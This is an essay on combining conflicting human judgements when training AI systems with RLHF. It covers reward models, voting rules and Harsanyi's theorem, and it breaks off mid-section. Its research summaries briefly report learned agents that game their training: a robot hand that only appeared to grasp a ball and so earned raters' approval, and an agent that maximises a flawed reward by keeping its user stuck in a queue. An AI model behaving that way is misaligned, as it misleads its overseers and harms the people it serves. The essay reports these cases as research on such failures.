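# Combining conflicting human preferences and beliefs when training AI systems

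## The problem of combining conflicting judgements

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgements into one collective judgement, as in elections and the training of AI systems. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It then writes fluently but tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers therefore ask people, called raters, to judge the model's answers, and they adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer.

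Raters can disagree because they have different beliefs or preferences. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their town should build a bypass, and the model drafts one answer in favour and one against. One rater picks the answer in favour because she expects the road to cut traffic. Another also wants less traffic, but picks the answer against because he expects a new road to attract more cars. A third accepts that the bypass would cut traffic, but picks the answer against because she would rather keep the meadow it would cross. The first two disagree about how the road would affect traffic, while the third cares more about the meadow, but the training data record only which answer each rater picked.

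Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its modern form dates from the 1950s. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers already face the questions of social choice theory about whose judgements to collect, in what form, and how to combine them.

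### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 from its older model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of its training.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote good answers to prompts, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. In the last stage, the language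 model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well.

The reward model needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference in their scores:

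$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, and with a gap of two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.

For the final stage it helps to think of the language model as a policy: for each prompt, a probability for every possible answer. Training rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

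$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where π_base(y) is the starting model's probability and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

The method worked well enough that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Models have since become far more capable, but developers still train them on human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model also lists preference data for reinforcement learning.

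Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO has the same aggregation problem, because it replaces the explicit score with an implicit one and does not determine whose preferences count.

### One score for people who disagree

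If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B for the same prompt, fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives the score gap d that makes these ratings most probable. At that gap, the predicted chance of preferring A is 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Suppose 100 raters all mildly prefer A, but each picks B three times in ten through haste or inattention. The fitting procedure treats them the same as raters who firmly divide 70 to 30, because the expected record is identical, and so the score gap is 0.85 in both cases. Among the hasty raters, that gap estimates a preference everyone shares, whereas the divided raters have no shared preference and the gap is a compromise between two groups.

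Policy training then uses this combined judgement. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability, then with β = 1 the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which matches the split among raters. With β = 5 it gives A almost 99% of the time. The model's behaviour then barely reflects the 30 raters who preferred B, and this can happen without anyone deciding that it should.

The usual defence of averaging is that disagreement is mostly error, which averaging removes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this defence: each person has a preference about the answers, the rating task captures it, and combining the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. InstructGPT offers some support. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and found that reward models trained on four groups predicted the remaining group's choices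 with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so raters within that pool were nearly interchangeable. But the pool was small and mostly English-speaking, and OpenAI had selected the raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers.

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters have different preferences or make mistakes. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is what we would expect if they shared every preference but made a mistake about one time in six, or if they never made mistakes but split 84 to 16 on every question. Most InstructGPT comparisons also came from a single rater, to save money, so the data seldom showed whether people disagreed about a particular pair of answers.

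Evidence from wider groups suggests that disagreement is not only due to error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research including PRISM, a dataset of the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries, which showed that views on how a model should behave are subjective and vary with context.

When raters split 70–30, what the split means depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' wishes to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case the minority have probably misread the instructions. They may provide evidence about a fact, in which case the majority are probably right, provided each rater is more reliable than chance and they err independently. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system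 behaves. In that case the minority have made no mistake, and the question is how a fair procedure should treat them. Coyne finds that published training pipelines often mix these roles without defending the choice.

Fitting a single score to the judgements of raters who disagree combines those judgements, even if the developer doesn't describe it that way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every objective that learns from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. The standard Bradley-Terry model, given enough data and the flexibility to assign any score to each answer, ranks answers by their Borda scores, which are the share of comparisons each answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives.

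The choice of rule can change everything about the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could as well be raters and answers:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of those six raters ranked A second, so A beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest result, A over B, so B wins. The three rules pick three different winners from the same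 23 rankings, and each rule has serious defenders.

No rule for combining rankings removes the difficulty altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule can meet three modest-looking requirements only if one person dictates the result. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings and return a consistent collective ranking. It must rank A above B if everyone does. And how it ranks A against B must depend only on how each person ranks A against B. One response is to give up the last requirement, as the Borda count does, and another is to ask people for more than rankings.

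### Utilities, beliefs and rules

A ranking shows that a rater prefers a thorough answer to a brief one, and a brief one to a refusal, but not by how much. A *utility function* represents the strength of these preferences with numbers, perhaps 10 for the thorough answer, 6 for the brief one and 0 for the refusal. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 30, 22 and 10 would represent the same preferences equally well.

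The numbers get their meaning from choices under risk. A *lottery* is an option whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts, such as tossing a fair coin to decide which of two answers to show. Suppose the rater is indifferent between getting the brief answer for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the thorough answer and a 40% chance of a refusal. That indifference places the brief answer at 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind.

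A person's *beliefs* are the probabilities that he or she assigns to the possible states of the world, and people seldom agree on them. For example, a rater may be 80% sure that the drug dose in an answer is correct. *Expected utility* combines beliefs with utilities by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a correct dose has a utility of 10 for this rater and a wrong one −20, the answer's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

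An *aggregation rule* combines several people's judgements into a collective ranking or choice. Majority vote between two answers is the simplest case. The least controversial requirement for such a rule is the *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. For example, if every rater prefers an answer whose code runs to one whose code crashes, the rule should rank the answer with running code higher.

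In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against starting from preferences, because people construct them from reasons and values, some of which can't be compared on a single scale. They propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards for particular social roles, and that AI systems follow those standards. This changes what people have to agree on, but a group drafting standards can split 70 to 30 as easily as a group comparing answers.

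### Ana, Ben and the moderation filter

A small example involves both values and beliefs. Ana and Ben use the same online platform and are on opposite sides of a political dispute. The platform's owner proposes an automatic filter that will remove some posts, and asks each of them to judge it. Neither knows whether it will mostly remove posts from Ana's side or from Ben's.

Each values the filter at +1 if it mostly removes the other side's posts and at −5 if it mostly removes their own side's. Having no filter is worth 0 to both. Each is 90% sure that the filter will mostly remove the other side's posts.

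| What happens | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Ana's probability, if the filter goes ahead | Ben's probability, if the filter goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter mostly removes Ben's side | +1 | −5 | 90% | 10% |
| Filter mostly removes Ana's side | −5 | +1 | 10% | 90% |
| No filter | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Ana's expected utility from the filter is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and so is Ben's. Since 0.4 is better than 0, both approve, and a form that recorded only whether they approve would show two votes in favour. But their agreement is suspect, because each approves expecting the other to bear the loss.

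### The decisions to make

Anyone who combines judgements like these has a series of choices to make, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. Whom to ask, and what to ask them. A yes-or-no question gets two approvals from Ana and Ben. Separate questions about outcomes and odds get the whole table.
2. Whether to add people's utilities together at all. Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which a collective ranking has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but a developer may doubt the conditions.
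3. On what scale to add them, and with what weights. Ben could multiply all his numbers by ten without changing any choice he would make for himself, and in a simple sum he would then swamp Ana.
4. How to combine probabilities. Ana gives a 90% chance that the filter will fall on Ben's side and Ben gives 10%, and the platform has one decision to take.
5. What to do when values and probabilities both differ. The owner can combine the two separately or work from each person's overall verdict, and must decide whether a unanimous verdict is binding.
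6. How to train a model on the result. A rule that works on a complete table of 23 rankings has to become a procedure that copes with one rater per comparison, and with prompts and answers that no rater has ever seen.

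## Choosing the raters and the questions to ask them

Raters may disagree because they are careless, hold different beliefs or have different values. Collecting more ratings averages out careless errors, and evidence can settle disagreements about consequences. Neither resolves differences in values, which require a rule for weighing one person's values against another's.

### Error, belief and value

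Suppose two raters, Carla and David, judge the chatbot's answers about the bypass, which might reduce traffic but would certainly destroy a meadow. For each rater, the net value of building it is the chance that it reduces traffic times the value of less traffic, minus the value of the meadow.

| | Chance that the bypass cuts traffic | Value of less traffic | Value of the meadow | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
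| Carla | 90% | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| David | 30% | 20 | 5 | 1 |

Carla is confident that the bypass will work but is fond of the meadow. David doubts that it will work but badly wants relief from the traffic. Because the bypass has a net value of 1 to each of them, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that each picks the answer in favour of it 73% of the time, and repeating the question would never distinguish them. A rater who firmly supports the bypass but clicks at random on 54% of questions would produce the same 73%.

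The difference matters when Carla and David learn new facts. If a traffic study convinces both of them that the chance is 50%, Carla's net value falls to −3 and David's rises to 5. She would then pick the answer in favour 5% of the time, and he would pick it 99% of the time.

Other questions can help show whether a disagreement comes from carelessness, beliefs or values. Asking raters the same question a week later can reveal careless answers. Asking "If the bypass were certain to cut traffic, would you build it?" tests their values, and asking how likely it is to cut traffic tests their beliefs. None of these tests is foolproof. A rater who misreads a technical answer will probably misread it the same way a week later, so a mistake can look like a stable preference.

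Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a well-known case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had grasped the ball and approved. Their values were fine, but ordinary training credits the approval to what the hand actually did. Lang and Forré propose crediting it to what the rater believed the hand did. They describe behaviour by features, such as "ball grasped", and model a rater's score by multiplying each feature's value by how strongly the rater believes it is present, then adding the results. They prove that the values can be recovered from the scores if the rater's beliefs, across all the cases shown, cover the combinations of features that can occur. The method requires knowing what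 the rater believed. They suggest that large AI models could approximate those beliefs, but the work is theoretical.

### What raters think the agent can do

Raters also hold beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer it. A car that learns from this rater but drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

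Dandekar and colleagues model the rater with Bradley-Terry, but score each action by how good it would be if the agent then behaved as the rater imagines it would. Ideally, then, the rater accurately predicts the behaviour of the best agent that training can produce from the available comparisons, though that agent may be far from perfect. They also prove that if a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained agent's return falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgement. The proof assumes error-free labels and an agent that learns each situation separately.

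They tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the raters assumed a value for that share, which could be wrong. When the agent made no random moves, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while raters who thought half its moves were random produced 3.47. When half its moves were random, accurate raters produced −7.36, and raters who assumed 10% produced −10.91. But when 10% of its moves were random, raters who assumed there were none produced 3.11, higher than the 1.47 from accurate raters.

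A study then tested whether such beliefs affect the labels people give. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, each pair showing one faster and one more cautious drive, all legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The group that saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. When one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

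I trust the direction of this result more than its size. Of 259 participants, only 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 per group and kept only answers given with extreme confidence. A crash video might also make people think about road safety in general. Still, the remedy Dandekar and colleagues recommend is easy to apply. They suggest showing raters typical, unselected samples of the current agent's behavior, because selected clips would bias the raters' answers.

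### Means mistaken for ends

Beliefs about the future can distort training even when they are correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but eats them for her health. Her assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

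Marklund and colleagues prove that this confusion arises in standard reward learning. When raters compare single steps and consider what will follow, the learned reward for a situation equals its whole expected future value, apart from a constant. The model then treats a useful stepping stone as good in itself.

The harm can be severe. In a version of their three-state example, a day at home is worth 0, a day in an airport queue −1, and a day's holiday 100. A chance to travel comes up after 98 days at home on average, so a full cycle takes 100 days and is worth 99, or 0.99 a day. If the reward model gives the queue +5 because people keep choosing to join it, the full cycle scores 105, or 1.05 a day, while staying in the queue forever scores 5 a day. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore keeps its user in the queue, at a true value of −1 a day, the worst possible result.

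The proof covers only this small environment. It depends on a reward that is rarely available and an unpleasant intermediate step where the agent can linger. A chatbot that answers one question has little opportunity to linger, but an agent on a long task has more.

### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Suppose, leaving beliefs aside, that each rater has a fixed utility for answers A and B. The developer wants the answer with the higher total utility and asks each rater to compare the two answers once. Consider two possible populations of 300 raters, all of whom follow the Bradley-Terry model.

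| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 raters | Prefer A by 2.20, so pick A 90% of the time | Prefer B by 2.20, so pick A 10% of the time |
| 200 raters | Prefer B by 0.85, so pick A 30% of the time | Prefer A by 0.85, so pick A 70% of the time |
| Expected votes for A | 90 + 60 = 150 | 10 + 140 = 150 |
| Total utility of A minus that of B | +50 | −50 |

Both populations split their votes evenly between A and B, but A is better for one population and B is better for the other. No algorithm can determine from these votes which population cast them, and more raters of the same kinds wouldn't help. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that different populations can produce identical votes but have different total utilities, unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility.

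Asking each person the same question twice doesn't distinguish the two populations either, because 33% of raters in each would pick A both times. Asking three times does, because 26.1% of the first population would pick A every time, compared with 22.9% of the second.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are enough. One of their methods scores each rater by the number of times he or she picks A. If a rater picks A in W of d comparisons, the score is

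$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}, \quad H_0 = 0$$

With three comparisons, the scores are 1.83 for three picks of A, 0.5 for two, −0.5 for one and −1.83 for none. The expected average is about +0.01 in Population 1 and −0.01 in Population 2. The true average gaps are +0.17 and −0.17, so three comparisons are enough to identify the correct winner on average, but they greatly understate the margin. This error shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons increases.

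Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect, and that no method can do fundamentally better. Making Δ ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed number of repeats per person, but this method then needs about a hundred times as many people. The theory assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful because people remember what they said. Existing datasets also tend to have few answers per rater. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for one, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

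### Two comparisons, or three options

Under a stronger assumption, one comparison per rater is enough. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a list of numbers and each rater by a direction in the same space. They assume that a rater's utility for an answer is how far the answer lies in that direction. With enough raters and the freedom to pose comparisons along any direction, asking each rater one question is enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility.

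This doesn't contradict the example of the two populations, because Ge and colleagues give every rater's direction the same length, whereas in that example 100 raters cared much more than the other 200. This assumption fixes in advance how strongly people's preferences count against each other, so a developer who adopts it is making a value judgement.

One comparison per rater can't show which preferences occur together. Suppose half the raters prefer long answers and half prefer technical ones. If each rater answers only one question, the developer learns the two percentages but not whether the same people want both. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of tastes, as does one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong. The distribution matters to anyone who cares about more than the average, because an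 answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest.

Asking each person two questions helps only if the developer records who answered them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the rater, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much preferences vary. Ordinary reward training works this way. Storing an anonymous rater number with each label takes almost no effort, but Ge and colleagues report that preference datasets typically leave it out.

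Another option is to show raters three answers and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models raters' utilities as normally distributed and allows them to be correlated, so that people who like one answer may also tend to like another. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally popular on average. Every pairwise vote then splits 50–50, however the utilities are correlated. Three-way votes do depend on the correlations. If the three utilities vary independently and equally, each answer wins a third of the votes. If the people who like A are nearly always the people who like B, C wins almost half, and A and B share the rest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices identify all the averages and correlations, up to a common shift and scale, and that pairwise choices cannot.

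In one simulation with strong correlations, a model was given a person's ranking of four options and had to predict their choice between two others. Training on pairwise comparisons gave 50% accuracy, no better than chance, while training on best-of-three choices gave 79%. Gains on real data were smaller. On a survey in which everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, the model reached 68% when trained on best-of-three choices and 65% when trained on pairs, while a simpler model that ignores correlations reached 66%. Modeling the correlations made more difference in choosing a two-item menu. The simpler model chose two kinds of tuna, which appeal to the same people. The correlated model chose tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion but pleases many people who don't care for tuna.

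### Ratings, money, time and probabilities

Asking for a rating is the most direct way to learn how much people like an answer. Ratings also show when both answers are bad, which comparisons don't show. But people use scales differently, so a 4 from one person may mean less than a 3 from another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied aesthetic judgements and found that raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Pairwise comparisons of the same kind of material produced closer agreement.

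Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for cardinal feedback, which records the size of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another has slightly better style on two other prompts. Comparisons would record one win for the first model and two for the second. Someone who cares mostly about safety and someone who cares mostly about style would give identical labels on every prompt, yet they want different models. Any algorithm that uses only those labels must therefore choose the wrong model for one of them. Bradley-Terry scores don't solve this because they depend on how often raters prefer an answer. Almost everyone prefers both the correct spelling and the safe dose, so the two improvements look equally large.

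Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than making an ordinary comparison. In a small test, the labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on ordinary comparisons.

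A full training run gave more mixed results. The model trained on stated amounts preferred the right answer about as often as the DPO model (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when each case was weighted by the stated amount (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). The method is designed to make this trade, but we would also expect it from scoring a model on the quantity it learned to predict. On Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of wins against GPT-4, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of contests and the DPO model won 3.8%.

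Money is an imperfect measure of how much people care. The labellers never paid the amounts they stated, and a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's own standard deviation, which makes the scales similar but erases any real difference in how much the labellers care. This matters less for their purpose of serving one developer's preferences than it would for combining the public's preferences. People who know that larger amounts carry more weight can also exaggerate.

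Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes may show how strong a preference is without an extra question, because close decisions tend to take longer. Long answers and distractions also slow people down, so response times need careful adjustment.

The amount of money or time a rater offers for an answer doesn't separate his beliefs from his values. He may offer little for a medical answer because health matters little to him or because he doubts the answer is right, so the developer has to ask about probabilities separately. The developer can then check the separate answers against the rater's overall opinion. For example, Ana's probability and utilities for the moderation filter imply that she should approve of it. If she says that she opposes it, she has made a mistake or the questions have missed something she cares about. This check requires three extra questions, and people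 are often poor at stating probabilities.

### Whom to ask

Coyne distinguishes between the roles that raters can play. Raters who provide evidence should be experts, such as pharmacists for a question about a drug dose, while raters who represent the public should be a sample of it.

A Malaysian survey shows how much the choice of raters can matter. *Hidden Consensus* cites the Merdeka Center's 2024 survey of young people, who split 49% to 48% over whether to keep privileges for Malays and indigenous groups or treat everyone equally. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. If raters came mainly from one of these groups, a model would learn from a clear majority, but the group chosen would determine which view that majority held.

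Small panels add random error to this bias. If a population splits 70–30 and three people drawn at random from it judge each answer, the minority's choice wins the panel vote 22% of the time. A larger panel reduces this error, but it can't correct the bias from a pool that leaves people out.

*Hidden Consensus* cites research by Ali and colleagues (2026), which found that the demographic mix of raters, the handling of disagreement, the rating scale and the optimisation method can all change how the trained model behaves. Recruiting a diverse pool of raters may therefore make little difference if a majority vote then replaces their individual judgements.

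*Hidden Consensus* also reports its own study of what such a vote discards. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one of them.

That figure is weaker evidence of structured disagreement than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If every judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study gives good evidence that forced choices hide acceptable alternatives, but it doesn't show that raters fall into camps.

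### Clustered disagreement

Unlike random error, shared tastes leave a pattern across questions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found a clear pattern in film ratings from Netflix. Their model estimated a correlation of 0.66 between people's utilities for two *Lord of the Rings* films, and −0.45 between *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation*. Someone's opinion of one film therefore helps to predict their opinion of another, which careless clicking could not explain.

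Judgements of AI answers show signs of the same thing. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note that raters agree only about 63% of the time on a widely used Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness, where coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. They built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for an answer instead of one number. These scores formed more separate peaks as disagreement among repeated human ratings grew. Several peaks suggest distinct groups of opinion, since noise around a shared view would normally produce only one.

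*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) describes three ways to sort labels into groups: by the similarity of the reasons raters give, by a standard list of human values, or by raters' age, ethnicity or location. A model then learns to predict each group's judgements separately, with probabilities that match how often that group gives each label. Demographic data are easy to collect, but people of the same age and ethnicity often disagree. Raters' reasons are closer to the source of the disagreement, but they mix beliefs with values. For example, "It will only attract more cars" is a prediction, while "I would miss the meadow" is a preference. Grouping reasons by similarity won't necessarily separate predictions from preferences, so a developer who wants to know which disagreements evidence could settle still has to ask the raters.

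## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding utilities

A developer who knows how much each rater likes each answer still has to combine these utilities. The obvious method is to add them. A developer who worries about minorities might instead pick the answer that gives the worst-off rater the highest utility, to avoid giving anyone a terrible answer. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that rules out this second method and every other except a weighted sum, based on premises that are each hard to reject.

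### What the theorem states

The premises concern preferences over lotteries. A person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if they meet four conditions:

1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. Someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z.
3. Continuity. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.
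4. Independence. Someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions.

Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem in its usual modern form. Suppose that every individual satisfies the axioms and that the collective ranking does too. Suppose also that the collective ranking meets two versions of the Pareto principle. Under *Pareto indifference*, it treats two lotteries as equal whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Under *strict Pareto*, it favours a lottery whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Then, if U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utility functions and W is the collective one, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

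$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b$$

The constant in this weighted utilitarian rule only moves the zero point. The weights are the same for every lottery, so the rule can't give extra weight to whoever is doing worse.

### Two raters and a coin

Suppose two raters judge three answers about the bypass. Answer A argues for the road, B argues against it, and C is a bland summary that neither rater likes much. The developer could also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. Such a lottery is practical because a language model already draws its answers at random.

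| | First rater | Second rater | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A rule that protects the worse-off rater picks C, because A and B each leave someone with 0. But both raters prefer the coin flip to C. If the rule evaluates the coin flip by its possible outcomes, each of which leaves one rater with 0, it ranks C above the coin flip and violates the Pareto principle.

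The rule's defender could apply it to the raters' expected utilities instead. The coin flip then scores 0.5 and beats C, as both raters prefer. But A and B each score 0 on this rule, and the axioms require a mixture of two options worth 0 to be worth 0 as well. In practice, a model that followed the rule would toss the coin and then choose C anyway, because C scores 0.4 and whichever option the coin selects scores 0.

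A weighted sum avoids both problems. If the weights add up to 1, the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5, while C scores 0.4 whatever the weights. C could win only if the raters valued it at more than 0.5.

Someone who wants to protect the worse-off rater can still reject the Pareto principle for lotteries and keep it for certain outcomes. Both raters like the coin flip only because neither knows who will lose. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico take this view, and Mongin and Pivato quote their advice that policymakers should care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". This is a serious argument for a single grave decision, such as whether to build the road, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that flips a coin for each of 1,000 similar prompts. If utilities add up across prompts, each rater would almost certainly get between 450 and 550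 from the coin flips, compared with 400 from C, so even the unluckier rater would do better.

### The proof

The same example can illustrate the proof on a small scale. Suppose we add a refusal, which both raters value at 0, and set its collective value to 0. Let *a* and *b* be the collective values of A and B. A lottery with a 40% chance of A, a 40% chance of B and a 20% chance of a refusal gives each rater an expected value of 0.4, the same as C. Both raters are indifferent between this lottery and C, so the collective ranking must treat the two as equal. The lottery's collective value is 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*, so C must have that value too.

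An answer D might be worth 0.8 to the first rater and 0.6 to the second. An even chance of D or a refusal gives them 0.4 and 0.3, and so does a lottery with a 40% chance of A, a 30% chance of B and a 30% chance of a refusal. Half of D's collective value is therefore 0.4*a* + 0.3*b*, which makes D worth 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*. The same reasoning applies to any answer, so its collective value is the first rater's utility times *a* plus the second rater's utility times *b*.

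Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a similar argument about dividing fruit between two people. It requires options like A and B, each of which benefits one person and leaves the other at zero. They point out that Harsanyi's own proof relied on such options without stating the assumption that they exist, and Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call that proof faulty. The assumption is doubtful for raters, who all read the same answer and may never have such separate interests.

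*A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) gives a general proof that doesn't need it. The proof represents each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the utilities it gives to the individuals and its collective utility. With two raters, their utilities give a position on the floor, and the collective utility is the height above it. The mixtures of two lotteries fill the line segment between their points, so the set of all points is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

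Pareto indifference requires two lotteries with the same position on the floor to have the same height. The points therefore form a sheet, with no point directly above another. A convex sheet must be flat. If it bulged, the straight line between two of its points would pass above or below the bulge, and the set would contain two heights over the same position. A flat sheet has the equation

$$\text{height} = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + c$$

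which is a weighted sum plus a constant. Pareto indifference alone doesn't determine the signs of the weights.

To find the signs, De Meyer and Mongin look at the differences between pairs of points. Let V be the set of all these differences and their multiples and sums. If strict Pareto holds as well as Pareto indifference, V contains no vector (z₀, z₁, …, zₙ) in which the collective coordinate z₀ is zero or negative and every individual coordinate is zero or positive, except the vector of zeros. Such a vector would mean that a change hurt nobody, and either helped someone without raising the collective utility or lowered it while leaving everyone indifferent. A standard theorem on separating convex sets then supplies numbers ν₀ < 0 and ν₁, …, νₙ > 0 such that every vector in V satisfies

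$$\nu_0z_0 + \nu_1z_1 + \dots + \nu_nz_n = 0$$

Dividing by −ν₀ expresses any change in collective utility as a sum of the individual changes, with positive weights νᵢ/(−ν₀).

### What each Pareto condition gives

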